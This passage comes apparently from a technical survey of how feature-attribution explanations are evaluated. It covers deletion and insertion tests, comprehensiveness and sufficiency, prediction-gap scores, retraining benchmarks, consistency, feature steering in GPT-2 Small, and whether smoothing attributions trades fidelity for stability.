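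Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the attribution and instead querying the network about the change in question. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect in one feature over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries. Infidelity is a similar check that takes less computation. If the perturbation changes x1 by 0.05, the attribution of 0.1 for network B has an infidelity of 0.0034, which is worse than the 0.0025 for an attribution of all zeros, so the score reveals an error that can't be seen from the attribution alone.

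## Testing an attribution by removing or keeping features

Infidelity uses every number in an attribution. A simpler check is to remove either the highest-ranked features or all the others, then run the network again. Like top-k overlap, most scores of this kind use only the ranking.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests for images in *RISE*, the paper that introduced the explainer of the same name. They wanted to avoid grading attributions against human-drawn outlines of objects, because a network may rely on the background.

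The *deletion* test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
2. Blank out the highest-ranked pixels, one batch at a time, and record the probability of the originally predicted class after each batch.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top share t of features removed) dt

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good:

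insertion = ∫₀¹ f(blurred x with the top share t of features restored) dt

In the running example, removing either feature lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, so both possible rankings have a deletion area of 0.025, a quarter of what it would be if the output never fell. The insertion area is also 0.025, because the output stays at 0 until both features are back. Any attribution, even a random one, therefore gets a good deletion score and a poor insertion score. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), where either feature is enough for the full output, both areas are 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion. In both examples, the areas depend on how the network combines its inputs and not on the explainer.

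On real images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes its own explainer, reports that sharply concentrated maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, defined a pair of scores for a chosen set of words R:

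comprehensiveness = f(x) - f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) - f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the chosen words should lower f. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because the chosen words alone should keep f close to its original value.

| Network and input | Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
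|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (0.6, 0.5) | x1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | x1 and x2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | x1 | 0 | 0 |
| | x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

In the running example, naming only x1 gets the highest possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, because the network needs both features. In the second network, the same attribution gets zero comprehensiveness and perfect sufficiency, because x2 can replace x1. The scores conflict because a list of important features can be read in two ways, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* distinguishes. The list can mean that the prediction *depends* on the named features, or that those features are *enough* to support it. Anyone using these scores has to decide which meaning readers will take from the attribution.

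Selecting every feature gives perfect sufficiency, so a comparison is fair only if each explainer selects the same number. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-ranked words as people had highlighted on average. They also averaged each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid relying on a single cut-off.

Their results show why scores need to be compared with those of a random ranking. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while random rankings had 0.058 and 0.330. But on articles about clinical trials, random rankings had a sufficiency of -0.026, which is nominally better than LIME's score on the reviews. The negative sign means that the model was slightly more confident with most of the article missing. Raw scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared with each other.

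LIME scored better than gradients and attention weights (the weights a language model gives to each word) on both measures in six of the seven datasets, partly because it works by deleting words and recording the output, which is close to what the tests do. Attention weights were the best match for the words people had highlighted on five datasets but had lower comprehensiveness than gradients on all seven, so agreement with people was a poor guide to what these models relied on.

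### Faithfulness correlation

A ranking can be right while the numbers behind it are badly wrong. *Faithfulness correlation*, which Bhatt and colleagues defined in the same 2020 paper as average sensitivity, uses the numbers. For many random subsets S of a fixed size, it sets the features in S to a baseline and correlates the resulting drop in output with the subset's total attribution:

correlation over S of: (sum of φ_i for i in S) and (f(x) - f(x with S at baseline))

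A value of 1 is best. With 20 features there are 184,756 subsets of size 10, so in practice the score comes from a sample of them. Bhatt and colleagues warn that this estimate may be inaccurate.

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number does not change the correlation. If the subsets all have the same size, neither does adding the same constant to every attribution. The linear network 3 × x1 + 2 × x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the true contributions are 3, 2 and 1, shows the difference between the scores.

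| Attribution | Deletion area | Comprehensiveness of top feature | Faithfulness correlation, single removals | Infidelity, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 2.33 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (300, 2, 1) | 2.33 | 3 | 0.87 | 29,403 |
| (103, 102, 101) | 2.33 | 3 | 1 | 10,000 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 3.67 | 1 | -1 | 2.67 |

The first three attributions rank the features identically, so they get the same deletion and comprehensiveness scores. The third makes the features look almost equally important, but it still has a perfect correlation. The fourth ranks the features backwards and comes last on every score except infidelity. There it beats two attributions with the correct ranking because its values are closer to the true ones. Decker and colleagues apply the correlation to any perturbation distribution, so an evaluator can compute it from the same network runs as infidelity. If the perturbations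 remove different numbers of features, adding a constant to every attribution changes the correlation.

The correlation is undefined when all the drops are equal, as they are in the running example. Nearly equal drops are worse in practice, because the correlation is then defined but means little. If the two drops were 0.100 and 0.101, the correlation would be 1 or -1 depending on which feature had the larger attribution.

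### Prediction gaps: PGI and PGU

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, shake features instead of removing them. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) adds a little Gaussian noise to the top k features, holds the rest still, and averages the size of the change in the prediction. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) adds the noise to all the other features instead:

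PGI = E |f(x) - f(x with noise on the top k)|

PGU = E |f(x) - f(x with noise on the rest)|

High PGI and low PGU are good. OpenXAI makes 100 noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reports the area under each score as k varies. Both scores depend only on how the attribution orders the features, not on the values it assigns them, as *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes for PGI.

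At k = 1 in the running example, PGI and PGU are both 0.071, whichever feature ranks first. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), both are zero because noise of 0.1 leaves x1 + x2 well above 1. Every attribution therefore gets the worst possible PGI and a perfect PGU.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes a similar objection using a classifier that outputs 1 when x1 is positive and ignores x2. At the point (2, 2), x1 is the more important feature. But with noise of 0.1, changing the prediction would take a move of 20 standard deviations, so PGI is zero for both the right and wrong rankings. With noise of 1, the prediction flips about 2% of the time, and PGI starts to favour the right ranking. A PGI score therefore can't be interpreted without its noise level. The paper also argues that nobody can tune the noise without already knowing the correct explanation. That is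 too strong, because the application can determine the noise level. A lender, for example, might care about changes in income of up to 10%.

Units also affect scores based on feature rankings. For the network x1 + 2 × x2 at (3, 1), the contributions are 3 and 2, so SHAP ranks x1 first. Equal noise on each feature changes the output twice as much through x2, so PGI scores the gradient's ranking higher, which puts x2 first. By default, OpenXAI leaves out the multiplication by input in Integrated Gradients, so that method gives per-unit effects, while SHAP and gradient times input give contributions. Part of any PGI gap between Integrated Gradients and the other two therefore comes from the units.

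The same mismatch complicates a recent test of whether the attribution *values* are accurate. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied SHAP and LIME to 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 models of wine quality. Shifting the top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one in 94% of the house-price cases and 74% to 80% of the wine cases. They then checked whether the top two features' effects stood in roughly the same ratio as their attributions. The ratios failed to match in 33% to 70% of cases. They conclude that the magnitudes are poorly calibrated even when the ranking is right. But because they shifted every feature by the same amount, even exact SHAP values for a linear model would often fail this check, so not all the failures are evidence that the explainers are inaccurate.

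| Score | Uses | Ignores | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | ranking | values | lower |
| Insertion | ranking | values | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | which features are in the top k | values, order within the top k | higher |
| Sufficiency | which features are in the top k | values, order within the top k | lower |
| PGI | ranking | values | higher |
| PGU | ranking | values | lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | values | scale | higher |
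| Infidelity | values and scale | nothing, unless rescaled first | lower |

### Inputs the network never saw

A photograph with grey holes, or a review with a fifth of its words missing, is unlike anything in the network's training data. This creates the *off-distribution problem*, in which the output may drop because important information was removed or just because the input is strange.

Suppose a network outputs x1 when x2 is at least 0.5 and outputs 0 otherwise, and in real data x2 always lies between 0.5 and 1. At (0.6, 0.8), setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. A removal test therefore rates the two features as equally important, although no realistic change in x2 would affect the output. This rating is useful to someone worried about faulty sensors or deliberate tampering, but it misleads someone who wants to know why the network's output differs between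 real cases.

Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that removal can add evidence as well as take it away; for example, if the pixels restored to a plain background form an oval, a classifier may label the image a balloon. They used blurring for insertion because it avoids sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings and they wanted to fool it as quickly as possible. That aim makes the problem worse, because an attribution can score well by picking out the pixels whose removal confuses the network most.

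Using small noise, as PGI does, is one way to keep perturbed inputs near real data. In the example above, noise of 0.1 pushes x2 below 0.5 only about once in 700 draws, so PGI correctly favours x1. But small noise also means that PGI misses the effects of larger changes, as described earlier.

### Retraining and better fill-ins

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *Remove and Retrain* (ROAR). ROAR removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images so that they resemble its training data, and measures that network's accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. In the paper's toy dataset, removing the uninformative features first didn't lower the retrained model's accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and the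 informative ones began to be removed.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The 2018 paper repeats the training five times for each explainer and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with eight explainers, five levels of removal and three repeats, which makes 120 training runs. This was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

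A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the original. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that one doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, because it learns to use the other. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a network might rely on a hospital's printed marker although the lungs show the disease just as clearly. A network retrained without the marker would learn from the lungs and stay accurate, so ROAR would penalise an attribution that correctly identified the marker. ROAR is better suited to finding which features in a dataset carry information than to auditing a deployed network.

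A retrained network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed region. If an explainer outlines a goldfish, for example, the blanked region is fish-shaped. *Remove and Debias* (ROAD) reduces this problem by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the region hard to detect. It tests the original network without retraining. It assumes that features can be predicted from their neighbours, which is reasonable for pixels but has no obvious equivalent for income and age.

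*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attribution maps. This is a serious fault because blurring can raise an explainer's scores on both benchmarks, even though it uses only the map and so can't add any information about the network.

Another option is to mask random features throughout the network's original training, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. The masks don't depend on any attribution, so they can't favour an explainer by leaking which features it selected. But this has to be done before deployment, and it produces a different network that may be less accurate. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adapts the idea to existing networks by fine-tuning a copy on randomly masked inputs. During the test, it removes only a random part of the selected features, so that the test inputs resemble the ones used for fine-tuning. The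 scores then describe the copy, so someone has to check that it still behaves like the original.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* scores attributions without altering the inputs. Its score, AXE, uses a nearest-neighbour model to check whether the highest-ranked features separate the network's predictions. For the classifier that uses only the sign of x1, real points with a similar x1 mostly share a prediction, while points with a similar x2 can have different predictions. AXE can't distinguish a feature the network uses from one that merely varies with it, so a perfect duplicate of x1 would score as well as x1, even if the network didn't use the duplicate.

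### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also work only with real inputs. Their first criterion, *consistency*, is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction:

consistency at x = P( f(x') = f(x) ), given e(x') = e(x)

where e(x) is the explanation of x and x' comes from the data. If a classifier labels two landscapes differently but the explanation for both is "contains a zebra", that explanation can't account for the difference. Their second criterion, which they call *sufficiency* in a different sense from DeYoung and colleagues, covers every input to which the explanation *applies*, whether or not the explainer gave it there. If "contains a zebra" justifies the label "savannah" once, every picture with a zebra should get that label. This suits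 explicit rules. For most attributions it is unclear which other inputs they apply to, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess those only for consistency.

Suppose the running example approves loans when its output is above 0.2, and applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The gradient is (1, 1) for everyone whose inputs total more than 1. The network approves 64% of these applicants and rejects 36%, including the one at (0.6, 0.5), so the gradient's consistency there is 0.36. Applicants with the same gradient can get different decisions because the gradient measures the output's slope, while approval depends on the output's level.

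SHAP has perfect consistency, because completeness with a fixed baseline means that two inputs with the same attribution must have the same output. An explainer that always returned (f(x), 0) would also have perfect consistency, even though it would give x1 all the credit whatever the network did. Consistency therefore shows that an attribution contains enough information to recover the prediction, but not that it credits the right features.

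Consistency is also hard to measure when explanations seldom repeat. The estimator compares each input with others in the sample that have the same explanation, and scores an input zero if there are none. On the Adult income dataset, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the attributions coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the estimate at zero, and keeping only the signs of the attributions raised it to 0.33. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5.

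The result also depends on who is in the data. When they divided the Adult dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners, the most consistent explainer was Anchors, which returns if-then rules, in one group (0.934) and was SHAP in the other (0.885). They advise checking an explainer on the population it will be used on.

### Steering features inside a language model

Removal compares a feature's presence with its absence, but an *intervention* can more generally set a feature to any value, including a higher one, and can act on quantities inside the network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used interventions to test SHAP on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a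 long list of mostly inactive features. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes.

They then *steered* the language model by increasing one feature at a time, by an amount scaled to its usual activity, and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". They did this for 116 features that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

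| Rank correlation with the steering effect | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | -0.054 (not significant) |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | -0.157 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the link was weak. SHAP values did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". Integrated Gradients did no better on direction. Its rankings correlated with SHAP's, but this agreement was not evidence that either method was right.

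This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it first appears, for two reasons. First, SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from the language model, and the two may use the features differently. Second, the direction result rests on SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity in 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the average difference should be close to zero, and its sign may depend mostly on which background sentences were sampled. The probe's weights don't have this problem, which would explain why they predicted direction much better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched active features off, SHAP values for individual sentences did better than the averages, but their correlations with direction were still only 0.14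 and 0.09.

Unlike removal, steering can test a feature that is currently inactive. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so it doesn't show what the feature would do if present. Steering can also measure how the network responds to changes of different sizes, which would distinguish a network that depends on a feature from one that is merely insensitive to small changes in it. It doesn't solve the off-distribution problem, since a large enough push creates internal states that no real sentence would produce. Xie and Al-Moubayed limited this problem by choosing the smallest strength with a measurable effect.

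They also edited the text itself, in 100 pairs of sentences. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked an internal feature that changed above one that didn't 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, even though the model's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single one stands out.

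## Whether steadier attributions describe the network less well

The most stable explainer is one that ignores its input, so stability clearly reduces fidelity at the extreme. It is disputed whether it also does so in ordinary use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties an explanation should have, notes that making an attribution less sensitive can make it less faithful, but does not have to.

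The usual test case is smoothing, which extends SmoothGrad's averaging to any explainer. Researchers mostly agree that smoothing makes attributions steadier but disagree about whether it makes them less accurate, largely because they measure accuracy in two different ways.

### Why smoothing can improve both scores

Yeh and colleagues argue that infidelity and max-sensitivity need not conflict, partly because a very unstable attribution has to be wrong somewhere. In the running example, the inputs (0.551, 0.451) and (0.549, 0.449) lie on either side of the kink. The gradient is (1, 1) at the first and (0, 0) at the second, so it predicts that setting x1 to zero will lower the output by 0.551 at the first input and by nothing at the second. The true drops are 0.002 and 0. Since the true drops are almost equal but the predictions differ by 0.551, at least one prediction must be off by 0.27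 or more.

Averaging may remove some of this error. Their first theorem on smoothing concerns stability:

S_max(smoothed, x) ≤ average of S_max(original, z), over the altered copies z

Moving the input shifts every altered copy by the same amount, so the change in the averaged attribution is the average of the changes at the copies. The length of this average is at most the average length of those changes, and no copy's change is longer than that copy's max-sensitivity. The averaged attribution's max-sensitivity is therefore at most the average of the copies' max-sensitivities.

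In the running example, suppose the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 57% of the noisy copies of (0.6, 0.5) lie within 0.1 of the kink, so at radius 0.1 the theorem limits SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity there to 57% of 1.41, or 0.81. The true value is 0.53, compared with 1.41 for the gradient.

The theorem compares the smoothed attribution with the average over the copies, though, and the attribution at the original input may be more stable than that average. At (0.6, 0.5) and radius 0.05, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0 but SmoothGrad's is 0.25, because the share of its noisy copies that lie beyond the kink changes as the input moves. Smoothing replaces the sudden jump at the kink with a gradual change over a wider area, which makes the attribution less stable at some inputs.

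The second theorem concerns infidelity:

INFD(smoothed, x) ≤ C2 / (1 - 2√C1) × average of INFD(original, z), over the altered copies z

To define C1 and C2, take the attribution at a copy z and use it to predict the drop in output at the original input x. Call the gap between this prediction and the true drop at x the transfer error. Then, averaging over copies and perturbations:

C1 = (mean squared difference between the network's drops at z and at x) / (mean squared transfer error)

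C2 = (mean square of the transfer error after averaging it over the copies) / (mean squared transfer error)

Each constant is the largest value of its ratio over all inputs x. C1 is small when the network responds to a perturbation in almost the same way at x and at the copies of x, while the attributions at the copies have large errors. C2 is never above 1, and is small when the transfer errors have different signs and cancel. Averaging repeated measurements of a length is worthwhile under the same conditions, when the length stays the same and the errors go in both directions.

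The paper states the theorem for C1 up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but that range is too wide. The factor 1 - 2√C1 is positive only when C1 is below 1/4. At C1 = 0.5 it is -0.41, which would put a negative upper limit on a score that can't be negative. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the copies' average only if C2 is also below 1 - 2√C1, which is 0.37 when C1 is 0.1. The triangle inequality gives a better factor, C2 / (1 - √C1)², which is valid for every C1 below 1.

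### Smoothing attributions of images

Yeh and colleagues measured both scores on 50 images from each of three datasets. They smoothed over 200 random copies, with each pixel moving by up to 0.2. These are some of their results, with the value before smoothing on the left of each arrow:

| Explainer | Dataset | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
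| Integrated Gradients, per unit | MNIST | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient times input | MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient times input | CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Gradient times input | ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | ImageNet | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The paper says smoothing improved both scores for every explainer on every dataset. No score got worse, but two were unchanged to two decimal places: the sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10, and the infidelity on ImageNet of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The gains in fidelity were large on MNIST but very small on ImageNet, where smoothing halved the sensitivity of gradient times input but lowered its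 infidelity by only 4%.

Yeh and colleagues also computed attributions to minimize infidelity when squares of pixels are removed. On MNIST, these had the lowest infidelity (0.46) and the lowest sensitivity of the attributions measured in units of contribution (0.24). On ImageNet, they had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest sensitivity (1.33). Attributions were rescaled to length 1, so 1.33 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees between the attributions of two nearly identical photographs. Low infidelity therefore doesn't guarantee stability, though part of this sensitivity may be sampling noise. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, merged into blocks of four, the method has to estimate at least 12,544 numbers from 20,000 random perturbations.

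Too much smoothing can make attributions less faithful to the network. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Their evidence therefore supports moderate smoothing, and the right amount has to be found by measuring.

The choice of fidelity score can also change the result. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, a smoothing method that uses statistical tests to filter out unstable features. MeTFA made some explainers slightly less faithful on ordinary insertion and deletion scores, but significantly more faithful on the paper's modified versions, which reward robust features. The second result is less surprising than the first because MeTFA is also designed to favor robust features.

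### Fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) use a different measure of fidelity and argue that it can conflict with stability. They prove that an attribution's stability depends on the network's robustness, so a robust network already has stable attributions. For other networks, they show that averaging with a kernel, as SmoothGrad does, makes attributions strictly more stable. But they also prove that SmoothGrad's attributions can become less faithful as they become more stable, and they support this with experiments on six explainers and four network architectures.

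The strength of this result depends on what "faithful" means. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that with Gaussian perturbations and ordinary distance, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to the distance between the attribution and the network's gradient. The plain gradient is therefore perfect by this measure, and any smoothing that changes it makes it worse. The conflict is real under this measure, but it follows almost directly from the definition. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure can use large perturbations, for which the gradient may be a poor predictor, so smoothing may help.

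Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, use the same reference point. They prove that the distance between SmoothGrad and the gradient is at most

Λ × σ × √m

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of inputs and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. The limit on the loss of fidelity therefore grows in proportion to the noise. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks. With the running example's weights and noise of 0.1, the formula gives 0.28, but the true distance between (1, 1) and (0.76, 0.76) is 0.34. The constant Λ is only large enough for activation functions whose slope changes gradually.

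Ye and Farnia call attributions stable when networks trained on different samples of data give similar attributions for the same input. They trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet and found that the networks' SmoothGrad maps resembled each other more than their gradients did. The maps also differed from those gradients. Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, they recommend high fidelity for debugging and high stability for studying the phenomenon that the data represent.

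Denoising attributions can hide part of a real difference between networks. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal et al., 2020) compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to ignore adversarial noise. The two classifiers' gradients were different, but several denoising methods made the classifiers look about 1.5 times more similar.

### The gap between the network and its smoothed version

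SmoothGrad's attribution is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noise. In the running example with noise of 0.1, the averaged function outputs 0.12 at (0.6, 0.5) and has gradient (0.76, 0.76) there, while the network outputs 0.1. The loss of fidelity therefore comes from the difference between the averaged function and the network.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure this difference for images. They treat an attribution map as a sum of waves. Broad patches of colour come from low-frequency waves, and speckle that changes from pixel to pixel comes from high-frequency ones. If S(ω) is the power of the map at frequency ω, its *expected frequency* is

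EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

A grainy map has a high expected frequency. The *explanation gap* is the difference in expected frequency between the original network's gradient and the gradient of its smoothed version. More smoothing produces a cleaner map and a larger gap.

They also ask whether the speckle is noise at all. Their main theorem is that for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the high-frequency content of the gradient reflects sharp transitions in the network's function. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded the ReLU's corner was, using ten random starting points on each dataset. Expected frequency rose as the corner became sharper. This suggests that at least some of the speckle accurately reflects the network, and that SmoothGrad removes it.

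A large gap shows that smoothing has changed the map, but the maps can differ even when the gap is zero. Flipping a map from left to right, for example, could move every highlight to the wrong side of the picture without changing the expected frequency. The formula as written also depends on scale, since halving every attribution divides the expected frequency by four. Expected frequency describes how an attribution varies across the pixels of one image, whereas stability concerns how it varies between images, so a map can be smooth across pixels without being stable.

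### One attribution, two results

The running example shows how both sides can be right. Each of SmoothGrad's two entries equals the share of noisy copies that fall where the network slopes. When the noise is 0.1, this share changes near the kink by up to 2.8 per unit of x1 + x2, and x1 + x2 changes by at most 1.41 per unit of distance. Because the two entries change by the same amount, the attribution changes 1.41 times as much as either entry. The attribution therefore changes by at most 2.8 × 1.41 × 1.41 = 5.6 per unit of distance, while the gradient has no such limit.

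Two infidelity scores then give opposite results. One is computed by removing either x1 or x2 with equal probability, and the other by lowering a single feature by 0.05.

| Noise | Attribution at (0.6, 0.5) | Fastest change anywhere | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, lowering one by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | unlimited | 0.205 | 0 |
| 0.05 | (0.92, 0.92) | 11.3 | 0.168 | 0.00002 |
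| 0.1 | (0.76, 0.76) | 5.6 | 0.103 | 0.00014 |
| 0.2 | (0.64, 0.64) | 2.8 | 0.064 | 0.00033 |
| 0.5 | (0.56, 0.56) | 1.1 | 0.043 | 0.00049 |

At noise of 0.1, smoothing halves the infidelity for removals. The gradient predicts that removing x1 will lower the output by 0.6, SmoothGrad predicts 0.46, and the true drop is 0.1. For the small change, the true drop is 0.05, which the gradient predicts exactly, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.038. A researcher would therefore conclude that smoothing improves both stability and fidelity if they tested removals, but that greater stability reduces fidelity if they tested small changes.

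Which attribution better predicts the network's output depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. If one input falls by more than about 0.114, SmoothGrad is more accurate. For smaller decreases the gradient is more accurate, and for increases of any size it is exact, because the network's slope stays the same in that direction.

SmoothGrad's improvement for removals comes only from scale, because the gradient and SmoothGrad both give the two features equal values. If each attribution is first multiplied by its best constant, as in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, both have an infidelity of 0.00008. Without rescaling, SmoothGrad's entries fall only to 0.5 even with unlimited noise, which gives an infidelity of 0.031. An attribution of all zeros has a lower infidelity of 0.01, and occlusion has an infidelity of 0.

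Smoothing can also correct the relative sizes of the features' attributions. Yeh and colleagues' function with alternating gradients has the gradient (1, 0) at (20, 11.9), which implies that the second input has no effect. But raising the second input from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing over a very large region changes the gradient to about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2. If the second input rose by only 0.05, the original gradient would correctly predict no change in the output, while the smoothed gradient would wrongly predict a rise.

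On the flat side of the running example's kink, smoothing makes the attribution less faithful under both tests. At (0.4, 0.5) the output is zero, the gradient is (0, 0), and lowering or removing either input changes nothing, so the gradient's infidelity is 0. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 gives (0.24, 0.24), and its infidelity for removals is 0.012. This is consistent with the theorem because the average infidelity over the noisy copies is higher, at 0.034. Yeh and colleagues say that this average is usually very close to the infidelity at the original input, but near a kink it may not be.

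The theorem also fails to predict the improvement at (0.6, 0.5). For removals there, the ratios that define C1 and C2 are 0.08 and 0.65, so the factor in the bound is about 1.5, or 1.3 in the tighter version. Neither factor guarantees that smoothing will bring infidelity below the copies' average of 0.127, but the smoothed attribution's infidelity is 0.103. Measuring infidelity before and after smoothing is more informative than checking the theorem's conditions.

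### Getting stability from the network

A network whose gradient changes slowly has stable and faithful gradients even if the attribution is not smoothed. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, its max-sensitivity at radius r is at most L × r, and its error in predicting the effect of a perturbation of length d is at most L × d² / 2. Both limits shrink with L, as Yeh and colleagues observe in a similar derivation. But the second grows quickly with d, so it is a weak guarantee when whole features are removed. With the running example's corner rounded to give L = 5, the error for a change of 0.05 is at most 0.006, but the limit for removing x1 is 0.9, more than the network's entire output.

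*Adversarial training* can make a network smoother by training it on inputs altered slightly to cause the largest possible error. Yeh and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the size of the gradient and on how quickly it changes. They infer that minimising the adversarial loss in effect minimises these penalties too. The inequality doesn't establish this, because the adversarial loss can fall while its upper bound stays the same.

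Their experiment on MNIST supports the idea anyway. For gradient times input, adversarial training reduced sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36, and both scores fell for all eight explainers. Some of the drop may come from scale. Attributions rescaled to length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so a sensitivity of 2.32 shows that not all of these were rescaled. Infidelity also falls if the network's outputs become smaller.

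*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports a less favourable result. Adversarial training made gradients change less under Gaussian noise, but relative output stability, where lower is better, got worse on all three datasets:

| Gradient's relative output stability | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
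| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The paper concludes that attributions may fluctuate even when the network's output hardly changes. The score may explain part of this, because it divides by the change in the output. Adversarial training aims to reduce that change, so the score can rise even if the attribution has become steadier.

The last column shows the paper's remedy, a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during training and use. It recovered part of the loss without lowering fidelity on ROAD, the removal test that fills in missing pixels. ROAD tends to favour blurry maps, though, so it may be an easy test for a method based on blurring.

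In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Tiejin Chen also disputes the assumption that robust predictions imply robust attributions, and finds the two decoupled, as in the running example. Tan and Tian's free stability therefore depends on the kind of robustness a network has. A gradient attribution is stable only if the network's slope changes slowly.

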